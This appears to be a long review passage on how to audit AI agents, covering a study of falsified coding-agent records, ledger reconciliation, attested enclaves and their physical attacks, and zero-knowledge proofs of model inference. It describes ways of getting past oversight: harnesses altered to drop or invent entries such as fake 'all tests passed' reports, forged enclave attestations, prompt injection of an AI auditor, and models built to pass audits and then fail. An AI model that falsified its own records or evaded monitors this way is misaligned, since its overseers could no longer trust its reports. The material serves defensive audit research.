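In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on coding agents. They first looked in sixteen open-source frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the framework itself writes the log and, in one case, also computes its checksum. The other thirteen kept nothing comparable. A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. No person re-checked the verdicts on this property, and the sample left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

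The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by one harness, aider, and modified aider to falsify the record while writing it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. The way hash chains work made this result inevitable, but the runs show Zhao's corollary in working software.

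An unmodified harness also lost data. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the refusal. It treats calls with an argument it doesn't accept the same way. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the record. SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it refused, but an auditor checking whether the model had ever tried something forbidden could still have reached the wrong answer from a record that looked orderly. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

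### Whether a careful reader is enough

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recognise a false record by reading it closely. They had five harnesses attempt fourteen small software repairs, twice each, then copied 115 of the resulting records and removed, changed or invented one entry in each copy. They kept improving the script that made the changes until a model shown the original and the copy side by side could no longer pick out the copy much more often than chance. The detection rates below are therefore for fairly careful tampering.

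Three AI models and a panel of people then read the records one at a time. The last two rows of the table give results for comparing a record with an outside ledger, a check the researchers tested on records from other runs.

| Method | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |
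| Outside ledger, new records | 109 of 115 (95%) | 1 of 115, after later exemptions |
| Outside ledger, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 (97%) | 0 of 84 |

Gemini caught the most alterations of any reader, but it would also have wrongly flagged two in five honest records. Omissions were especially hard to detect, and neither Claude nor DeepSeek could distinguish aider records with a missing reply from honest ones. When the researchers asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones.

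The models were good at identifying the software fault, naming it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code. But they labelled 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check found that only 41% to 69% did. A confident and correct-sounding report from an AI auditor may therefore rest largely on what the agent said about itself.

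Newer models may notice more alterations that leave a trace, such as a test result that doesn't fit the next step. But Zhao's lemma implies that better reading can't expose a false record identical to one an honest run could have produced.

### Comparing the record with a ledger

Every coding harness has to call the model and act on the machine. Dai and colleagues put their second writer at these two points. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs) logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The resulting ledger is hash-chained and timestamped, as sealed logs are, but the harness doesn't write it.

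Two mechanical checks compare the ledger with the harness's record. The first looks for omissions, which are messages in the ledger that are missing from the record. The second looks for invented or rewritten entries, which appear in the record but not in the ledger. Each record format needs a short rule for splitting it into comparable pieces and a few exemptions for text that the harness may legitimately add. On the 28 false aider records, the first check found all 14 omissions and the second found all 14 inventions.

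A harder test used 115 altered records, in five formats, from runs with DeepSeek's model. The checks were run on one record at a time, as an auditor would see them, and reported 109 of the alterations. The false-alarm rate in this test is less reliable. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the checks flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exemptions after reading the records.

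To deal with the problem, the researchers settled every rule and exemption before starting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. This time the checks detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The omission check flagged 15 of those records, but it was correct to do so because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them. Rules that never fire would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the checks flagged all of them. In later tests of two more harnesses under the same rules, the checks detected 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms.

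The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. It found one gap, which they closed, and none of its attempts in a second round passed the repaired rules. But the repaired rules raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original rules had raised none.

### A harness that also deceives the model

Comparing the harness's record with a ledger of model traffic will not expose a false entry if the harness sent the same false information to the model, because the ledger will then contain it too.

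Dai and colleagues set up this case in 14 runs, using a harness modified to change a failing test's output into a pass before either the model or the record received it. In 11 of the runs, there was a failing result to change. The log of model traffic contained the false result every time, and it misled an AI examiner that had access to the ledger. The other half of the ledger, logged by the sandbox, included the test's own exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes to show whether it succeeded. Comparing those codes with the record revealed all 11 false results and raised no false alarms on 14 honest runs.

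In the chair example, the equivalent would be a harness that gives the model a false receipt showing that the warehouse received all 120 chairs. The order, the receipt and the invoice agree, so the model pays. The harness's log, the model traffic and the bank statement would all be consistent with a proper payment. Only the warehouse's record, or the delivery company's, would show that 20 chairs never arrived. An auditor therefore has to pick a second writer that observes the fact in dispute.

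### Who holds the second record

No single party sees everything an agent does, and the parties differ in how far they are from the operator.

| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payments from an account | Other accounts, and whether goods arrived | The bank |
| Mail gateway | Emails that pass through it | Messages sent through another service | Whoever runs it, often the operator |
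| Database counters | Queries to the database | Copies of the data held elsewhere | The database's administrator |
| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | What the harness did with a reply | The provider |
| Sandbox ledger | Model traffic, processes and files | Events on other machines | The operator |

The sandbox ledger gives the most detail, but the operator runs it. Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator and acknowledge that the ledger would prove nothing if the operator rewrote it. They looked for a copy the operator could not reach and found one at the company that supplies the model. The company had stored all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and each stored call matched the ledger's copy byte for byte. The two checks gave the same results from either copy.

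This is encouraging, but it has only been shown for one provider, and the researchers fetched the copies within 24 hours. An auditor who arrives in June would need a provider that still had its records from March. In the later runs with two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls, so more than a quarter had no outside record. Some operators run a downloaded model on their own machines, so they have no outside provider. When an AI company runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident, the provider and the operator are the same company.

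The most serious limit on this view is that an agent can take actions that avoid every recording point. Zhao lists such actions as ones an audit cannot cover even when every required record is present. Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. This confinement is practical for a coding agent in a sandbox, but a procurement agent has to reach banks, suppliers and email, each of which needs its own gateway or outside record. The operator also sets up the confinement, so a reviewer who distrusts the operator needs some other reason to believe it was in force.

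Zhao advises naming a second writer for each kind of consequential action and routinely reconciling the two records. For payments, a reviewer can make this easier by narrowing the claim to something like "Every payment from this bank account in March met version 3 of the matching policy." The bank's statement is by definition a complete record of those payments. The reviewer must then find out whether the company has other accounts, which financial auditors already know how to do.

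The overhead in the coding tests was small. The proxy added about one millisecond to a model call. The ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. But no run lasted more than seven minutes, and the tests covered five coding harnesses and one operator. An agent that works for weeks will go through crashes, software updates and clock changes, each of which can make records differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Nobody has yet measured how many false alarms these differences would cause.

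A second record is also a second copy of confidential information. The ledger in the coding tests held the full text of everything that passed between the harness and the model, which for a procurement agent would include prices, contracts and people's names. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records, which store hashes of them instead. Hashes are enough when two accounts match exactly, but the checks by Dai and colleagues also allow for differences in spacing and formatting, so both writers would have to put the text into a standard form before hashing it. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on who may see them and for how long. The bank already meets the first of these conditions, because it holds the date, payee and amount of every payment and never sees the rest of the agent's work.

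## The case for running the audit in attested hardware

A sandbox ledger is detailed, but the operator can rewrite it and may not want an outsider to read it. Supporters of attested hardware try to solve both problems with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of a processor. Its encryption and access controls should stop the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside, even with full administrative rights. The model, test code and data would go in the enclave, and the chip would sign a statement of which code ran. A reviewer could then check which audit was run on which model without seeing the test code or the model.

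Both sides of an audit have secrets. A company may refuse to hand over its model, and an auditor who hands over the test questions lets the company train the model on the answers. In the chair example, the secrets are prices and contract terms. The auditor's matching program could read the March orders, receipts and invoices inside an enclave and release only the number of violations and a few hashes. If the bank sent its statement to the same enclave, the program could compare the two sets of records in full instead of relying on hashes.

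### Attestation step by step

The details vary between chip makers, but an attested audit goes roughly like this:

1. The machine loads a program into the enclave, and the processor computes a hash of the code and its settings. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the enclave, and the secret key never leaves it.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the new public key and a random number from whoever is checking.
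4. The checker verifies the report.
5. The operator and the auditor encrypt the model, the test code and the data so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
6. The program runs the audit, and the enclave releases the result in a signed statement with hashes of the model, the test code and the data.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) breaks step 4 into three checks. The signature must be valid under the chip maker's certificates, the measurement must match one the checker already trusts, and the random number must be the one the checker sent. The last check stops an operator from replaying an old report. A reviewer who arrives in June can't send a random number to an audit that ran in April, so the auditor has to send one during the audit. The reviewer then needs a timestamp or a log entry to date the report.

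The second check requires somebody to read the program's source code, build the program and compute the hash that a genuine copy should have, because a measurement is only a hash. If nobody has read the code, a matching measurement shows only that the enclave ran an unexamined program.

The reviewer must also trust the chip maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the enclaves on AMD's server processors, says this means assuming that AMD built no back door into the chip, keeps its root keys safe, wrote firmware without exploitable flaws and hands out authentic certificates. In return, the reviewer no longer has to trust the cloud company's software or administrators. A chip maker has little reason to care how many chairs a customer paid for, so this looks like a good trade if the hardware works.

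### A protocol for testing models

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step protocol for running AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in attested hardware. Each step runs in its own enclave.

In the optional first step, the enclave shrinks the model by storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation) and attests that the smaller model came from the full one. The developer may need this step because enclaves have limited memory. In the second step, the developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall score in a transparency log. In the third step, a user sends a question to a model in an enclave. The enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited model's, then returns the answer with an attestation that links the model,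 its score, the question and the answer.

Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation in the second step binds the score to the hashes of the model and the test, but in their pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately. This is probably a slip, but a programmer who copied the pseudocode would leave the score open to editing. AIVS similarly left out the amount of a payment.

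The prototype ran a reduced-precision version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The baselines were the same reduced-precision model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and the full-precision model on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI.

| | Enclave | No enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
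| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the rest of the added cost came from running without a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU cost is for the run without an enclave. The enclave run cost about 48 times the GPU cost. At 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. Some GPUs now support enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that using them would cut the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not test this.

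The knowledge scores also show a gap in the first step. The enclave can attest that the small model came from the full one, but the two models answer differently, so the small model's score only estimates the full model's. The developer has to argue that the estimate is close enough, because a hash can't show that.

An audit of the purchasing agent's March records would be much cheaper because three-way matching is simple arithmetic and doesn't need a GPU or a large model. However, most of the records would come from the operator, so by Zhao's argument a clean result could not support the claim about March unless the enclave also received the bank's statement. The reviewer would then want the bank to confirm the statement's hash.

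### An AI auditor inside the enclave

Many audit questions, such as whether a company's software does what its documents describe, are too vague for a fixed program to answer. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes putting an AI auditor in the enclave to read the private files and answer an outsider's questions. The outsider gets only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

Before the audit starts, the operator computes a hash of every file and signs the list. The auditor then lists, reads and searches the files through a narrow interface. If a file doesn't match its hash on the list, the audit stops. The operator and the auditor each keep a hash chain of the conversation, starting from the hash of the file list, and sign it as they go. After each question, both also sign the answer together with the latest hash in the chain.

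The limit on answers protects the operator. Each answer is one of four options, which carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Someone trying to extract a secret 256-bit key one bit at a time would run out of questions. This bound covers a single session, so an operator that allowed several would have to add up the bounds for each.

Rowstron does not claim to stop prompt injection. A file could contain an instruction to ignore errors, much like the chair supplier's note, and the AI auditor might obey it. But the operator has to commit to the file beforehand and sign the conversation in which the auditor reads it, so proof of the trick survives. The detailed log is encrypted with the operator's key, so a reviewer who suspects a trick needs the operator's consent or a court order to see the proof.

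#### What was verified and what was measured

Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal tools, TLA+ and Tamarin. TLA+ is a language for describing systems, and its model checker works through their possible states. In the TLA+ model, the operator could show the auditor a clean and a malicious version of the same file, replay old signatures and try to forge new ones. The check confirmed that a reviewer never accepts a result unless the signed chain covers everything the auditor read, including any injected instruction. Tamarin analyses cryptographic protocols against an attacker who controls the network. It proved that such an attacker can't obtain the files or pass off a false auditor as genuine, and that the operator can't later disown the conversation. Both analyses cover a description of the protocol, but not the prototype's code or the AI auditor's judgement.

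Rowstron tested the system's judgement on 21 published computer science papers with public code, treating the code as private and asking five questions about each paper. The first two were whether the code implements the paper and whether there is good evidence that the paper's results came from it. When the code was paired with the right paper, the system answered yes to the first question for 18 of the 21 and to the second for 19. When the code was paired with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system answered no to both every time. An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes.

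A completely wrong paper is an easy case. In a harder test, on Rowstron's own unfinished code, the auditor noticed that the code lacked the limits on questions described in the draft paper.

The other three questions were only about the code, including whether it seemed complete and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should have been the same whichever paper the system had, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. (Rowstron's figure of under 20% fits only if the count includes all five questions.) The answer on cryptography changed for 8 of the 21 projects. A second AI tool, with full access to the files, disagreed with the system on 11 of the 105 original answers. In one case it found that source files the system had called complete were empty. Both tools used Google's Gemini models, so they may share mistakes that this comparison would miss, and Rowstron did not check every answer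 by hand.

Rowstron emulated the enclave and its attestation because the test machine's processor didn't support enclaves. The auditor also sent what it read to Gemini on Google's servers, because the models small enough to run inside an enclave were much weaker. The model company therefore sees the private files, and the reviewer has to trust it to return the model's real answers. Rowstron expects model companies to offer their best models inside enclaves soon, which would let attestation cover the model's reasoning too.

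### TRACE

Those two projects attest to an audit. TRACE (2026), a specification for records of AI agents, attests to the agent's own run. It stands for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. Its example record is for an agent that processes payments, and it brings the following together under one signature:

- the model's name and version, with a hash of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
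- the type of chip and the measurement of the software running on it
- a hash of the policy, and whether the software enforced it
- how confidential the data were
- a hash of the agent's tool calls, and how many there were
- a link to an entry in a public log

For the purchasing agent, such a record could show that version 3 of the matching policy was loaded and being enforced when the agent paid for the chairs. It would contain only a hash of the payment call, so the auditor would still need the call itself. Calls that bypass the attested software would not appear in the record. If the agent calls a model on another company's servers, the agent's enclave can't measure that model, so the auditor would have to trust that company for the hash of the weights unless the model also runs in an enclave.

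The published version of TRACE is 0.1, a developer preview whose later changes may break existing software. It supports Intel and AMD enclaves and Nvidia's H100 GPU. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification. The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't measure how many companies use TRACE to keep records.

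The specification's backers have a commercial interest in attestation. It came from OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI in enclaves. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute, helped develop it. AMD and Intel make the processors, and Microsoft rents out AI models that run in enclaves. According to OPAQUE (2026), Intel's investment arm is one of its investors, and the head of TII called the institute "both an investor and a partner". Governance by the Linux Foundation may keep any one of them from controlling the format, but they still share an interest in having regulators and customers ask for attested hardware.

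OPAQUE has used the Hugging Face incident to argue that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force during a run (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That is true, and attestation would help. Its chief executive went further and said that TRACE lets people "prove what [agents] actually did". A TRACE record can prove which software was running and fix the list of tool calls that passed through it, but this covers much less than everything an agent did.

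### When the operator holds the machine

The main objection is that the audited company often keeps the computer in its own building and so has physical access to it. Schnabl and colleagues say their design resists such attackers because the enclave encrypts its memory. Chip makers do not promise this resistance, and recent attacks show that physical access can defeat the chips' protections.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that records the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an observer can recognise values that repeat. The researchers used these patterns to recover the key used to authenticate attestations on Intel machines with fully up-to-date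 security status. With that key, they could sign a false report that any program had run in a genuine enclave. They also got AI workloads running without any protection to pass Nvidia's attestation.

On AMD's newest servers, they extracted a signing key from a program inside an enclave. This would probably be enough to falsify an audit, even though it doesn't forge AMD's attestations. In *Agentic Witnessing*, for example, the auditor signs its answers with a key held in the enclave's memory. An operator that stole the key could sign answers of its own, and the reviewer's three checks would all pass.

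Intel and AMD both replied on 28 October 2025, the day the researchers published. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did vary the encryption with every write, but they protected far less memory.

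The makers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A company that rents a server wants protection from the cloud provider's software and remote administrators, and can accept that the provider guards the building. That reasoning doesn't apply to an audit of a company that owns its servers, because the reviewer distrusts the company that guards the building.

Another attack needed no physical device. AMD's chips derive the key that signs attestations from a secret seed and the firmware's version number. In simplified form, the chip hashes the seed repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer versions. If version 10 needs 245 rounds, version 11 needs 244. Version 11 can compute the older key with one more hash, but version 10 can't reverse a hash to get the newer key. A flaw in old firmware should therefore not let anyone impersonate an updated machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in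 *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with this design, and could then forge attestations for any firmware version. Their attacker has full control of the server's software and can replace its firmware, as any company can on servers it owns. They demonstrated the attack on Milan only. A reviewer can't rely on a Milan attestation even if it reports up-to-date firmware, but can refuse attestations from that generation.

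### Proving who guards the machine

Defenders of enclaves reply that the audit should run in a building the operator can't enter, and that the reviewer should be able to check this. Ordinary attestation proves that a chip is genuine but not where it is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) adds proof of location. A cloud provider, for example, signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor in its data centres. The reviewer verifies the attestation as usual, then checks that the processor's number appears on one of the provider's certificates. A machine in the operator's own office would fail this check even if the operator had stolen its signing key, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that chip. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own chips, although AMD's is mainly for cloud providers.

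Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers with physical access to the certified organisation's own machines. The scheme therefore works well for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider with no stake in the audit. If the audited company certifies its own servers, the certificate shows only that the company under audit controls the evidence. Some of the largest AI companies run their own data centres, so an audit of their agents would have to run on another company's servers.

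Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that a reviewer can choose which to trust. A forger would then have to defeat each of them, but every extra enclave is another place from which the model or the test questions could leak. Using several makers also helps little if all the machines are in the operator's server room, since the memory attack affected both Intel and AMD.

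Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the dependence on hardware altogether, at a far higher cost in computing.

### The wrong test, or the wrong model

Even if the hardware works perfectly, an attestation shows which code ran, not whether the code was any good. Suppose the auditor's program compares invoices with purchase orders but doesn't check goods receipts. If the company ordered 120 chairs and the supplier billed for 120, the program finds nothing wrong, even if fewer chairs arrived, and the enclave attests to a clean result. Bicakci makes the same point about grant applications, where attestation can show that the approved model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

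A reviewer could find the missing comparison by reading the program, but part of an enclave's appeal is that the test can stay secret. Schnabl and colleagues address this by having the auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions beforehand. The reviewer then relies on the regulator to have read them properly. There is little reason to keep the matching program secret, so the auditor could publish its code and keep only the records private.

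The attested model may also differ from the deployed one. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this only in their third step, where the deployed model also runs in an enclave and every answer comes with an attestation. Few operators would accept that step if it cost nearly as much as the prototype did. Without that step, an operator could submit a cautious model for audit and deploy a cheaper one, or run the attested test ten times and publish the best score.

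The purchasing agent's behaviour depends not only on its model but also on its instructions, its tools and the harness that decides when to ask a person. If the operator changed one line of the instructions to tell the agent to trust suppliers' notes, the hash of the model would stay the same. So the attestation has to cover the instructions and the harness as well, and the operator needs a new attestation whenever it changes either.

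## The case for cryptographic proof of the computation

An operator with a $1,000 device in its own server room can forge a hardware attestation. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs want a check that doesn't depend on any chip. Such a proof is a file that anyone can test with ordinary software. Forging one would mean breaking a hash function or solving a comparably hard mathematical problem, even for someone who owns the machine that produced it.

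In the full version of this view, the operator publishes a commitment to its model once, and every audited result comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check such a proof at any later time without having the model, as Solberg (2026) points out in describing *Sable*, a system for proving what a language model wrote. A reviewer in June could therefore check a result from April without relying on a chip maker or the auditor's word.

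### The statement that a proof covers

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) sets out the usual statement to be proved. The model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), the input, the output and the commitment are public, while the weights are secret. The checking software accepts if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the architecture turn the input into the output. For the chair payment, the input would be the text the model received on 12 March, including the supplier's note, and the output would be the call that released the money.

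Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, list three properties that auditors need from a proof system:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the check always passes.
- Soundness: if the check passes, the operator really does hold weights that make the statement true. (The chance of an exception is tiny.)
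- Zero knowledge: the checker learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the weights.

Completeness in this sense is a property of the proof system, not of the operator's log, so a proof system can be perfectly complete even when the log omits half of the operator's payments.

### How a short check covers a long computation

To prove a computation, proving software first rewrites it as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and uses lookup tables for functions that don't fit this form. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a quick method can check a multiplication without repeating it. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) traces this method to Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977.

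Suppose the operator claims that W times X equals Y. W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), X has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to shrink each matrix to one column:

1. X shrinks to (5 + 60, 7 + 80), or (65, 87).
2. W times that column is (239, 543).
3. Y shrinks to (19 + 220, 43 + 500), which is also (239, 543), so the claim passes.

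If the operator had written 23 instead of 22, Y would have been (249, 543) and the check would have failed. The method saves no work on matrices this small. With a thousand rows and columns, repeating the multiplication takes a billion steps, while the check takes about three million.

In a zero-knowledge proof the checker can't see W, so the operator first commits to all the numbers and then proves facts about random combinations of them. A wrong answer can pass if the operator knows the random numbers before committing. Most systems therefore compute them from a hash of everything the operator has committed to. This also means the operator and checker don't need to exchange messages, so the proof can be stored and checked months later.

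Some proof systems start from public parameters that somebody generates from a secret, and anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, therefore trust such parameters only if they come from a publicly observable ceremony. Lim and Yong generated theirs locally for testing and warn that this would not be secure in real use. Solberg's system uses only hashes and doesn't need a secret.

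### What a proof costs in 2026

In 2024, ZkAudit showed that an operator could prove facts about a model's training and data without revealing either. Scaramuzza and colleagues say it worked on an image classifier and a recommendation model. Such proofs were still too expensive for routine use on language models, but the cost has since fallen quickly.

Proofs are already practical for small models. Scaramuzza and colleagues built software that runs a zero-knowledge audit from commitment to verification. Proving one output took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds for models that use tables of financial or census data, and about 7.8 seconds for image classifiers with up to 3.5 million parameters. For the smallest model, proving an output took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as running the model, but this delay matters little if an auditor asks for a few dozen proofs a year.

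*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar system, ZK-DeepSeek, for the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. Wang timed individual components, not the whole model. Proving one matrix multiplication for 24 tokens took 204,138 seconds, or nearly 57 hours. About 95% of that time went to the part of the proof that depends only on the weights, which Wang says the operator can reuse for later inputs. The code ran on a CPU, and Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

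Anthropic's FlashProve, published on 2 November 2026, proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second. The operator first spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

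| Work | What it proved | Proving | Checking | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One output of a small model | 0.4 to 7.8 s | under 0.4 s (table models) | Yes |
| Wang | One multiplication in DeepSeek-V3 | 57 hours | 0.3 s | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | 5 of 163 parts of a run of Llama-2-70B | 21 minutes | 46 s | No |
| Solberg | 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 19 s | No |
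| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens on Llama 4 Maverick | 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 17 s | Yes |

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If the purchasing agent ran on that model and each of its 2,000 payments in March took one request of that length, proving them all would cost about $128 and occupy one GPU for two days. The agent's operator could easily afford this. A company serving millions of customers probably couldn't, because in Solberg's system a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers, and FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. Attested hardware is a far cheaper option if a reviewer is willing to trust it.

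Each of Solberg's proofs leaks a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them entirely, so the system suits models that are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment can cover only a limited number of requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, gives each proof fresh randomness to remove that limit.

Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it gets them by adding up timings of separate operations on synthetic data.

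### The operator has to run the provable model

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, and their results can change slightly with the hardware or with how many requests run together. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a slightly different one that uses whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the two versions' scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests differed by less than two percentage points.

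Exact proofs require the whole-number version of a model, which rules out most audits of past decisions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 replies from an ordinary version of the model with the whole-number version's first choices, and none matched at every position. An operator that ran the ordinary version in March therefore can't produce exact proofs of its March decisions in April. It has to switch to the whole-number version before the period it wants audited.

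FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, which an agent reading a few invoices and a policy document would soon exceed. Solberg's system has proved up to 16,384 tokens for 28 cents.

Reviewers should check how much of a reply a proof covers. Solberg, who works on a competing system, notes that FlashProve checks only one token by default. An option checks every token, but against a looser standard, and it would still accept a reply that someone had cut short. If the agent wrote "release the payment and raise an exception", an operator could remove "and raise an exception". Sable's proof would expose the cut because it includes the rule for when the reply ends.

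### Proving a random sample

An operator can save money by proving only part of each computation, provided it learns which part only after committing to its intermediate results. Lim and Yong divide a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The operator commits to the numbers passed between the chunks, and a random challenge then selects three chunks for it to prove. The operator must also prove the first and last chunks every time, because they tie the run to the actual prompt and answer.

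If one of the other 161 chunks is false, the challenge selects it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. Over k audits of the same fault, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 3/161)^k, which passes 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch an operator that runs the wrong model every day, but a poor way to catch one false answer, such as a substituted decision about the chairs, because that answer is audited only once. An auditor with a particular reason for suspicion can demand more chunks, up to all of them, under the same commitments.

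The random challenge has to come from outside. If the software computes it from the operator's commitments, the operator can change a number, see which chunks are selected, and try again until the selection misses the false ones. An operator that had falsified half the chunks would need about eight tries on average, and Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per try on a small model. They propose that a separate service record one set of commitments for each request before anyone knows the challenge. A transparency log could do this if it refused a second set for the same request.

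*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a design that needs even less computation. The prover commits to a run of the model, then opens a few paths through it for the checker. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. However, the opened paths reveal some of the model's weights to the checker.

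### Passing the audit and failing afterwards

Luck and colleagues attack the way auditors use these proofs, without breaking the cryptography. Many schemes prove that a committed model did well on a particular set of test questions. An operator who knows the questions before committing to a model can prepare one that does well on them and badly on everything else, and every proof would still be valid. In one of their experiments, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy and then scored less than 30% on new questions of the same kind. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not detect the manipulation.

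Six of the nine published schemes examined were found to be at least partly vulnerable, although some of the six papers gave too little detail for a firm verdict. The fix is to test on fresh data independent of both the model and its training data, which in practice means choosing the questions after the operator has committed. A model that passes under these conditions provably also has the property in use, within a small error. The auditor can't reuse questions once the operator has learned many of them, so regular audits need a steady supply of new ones.

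This problem affects tests that are meant to predict behaviour. A claim about every payment in March predicts nothing, so it can't fail this way, but a customer also learns less from it about how the agent will behave in April.

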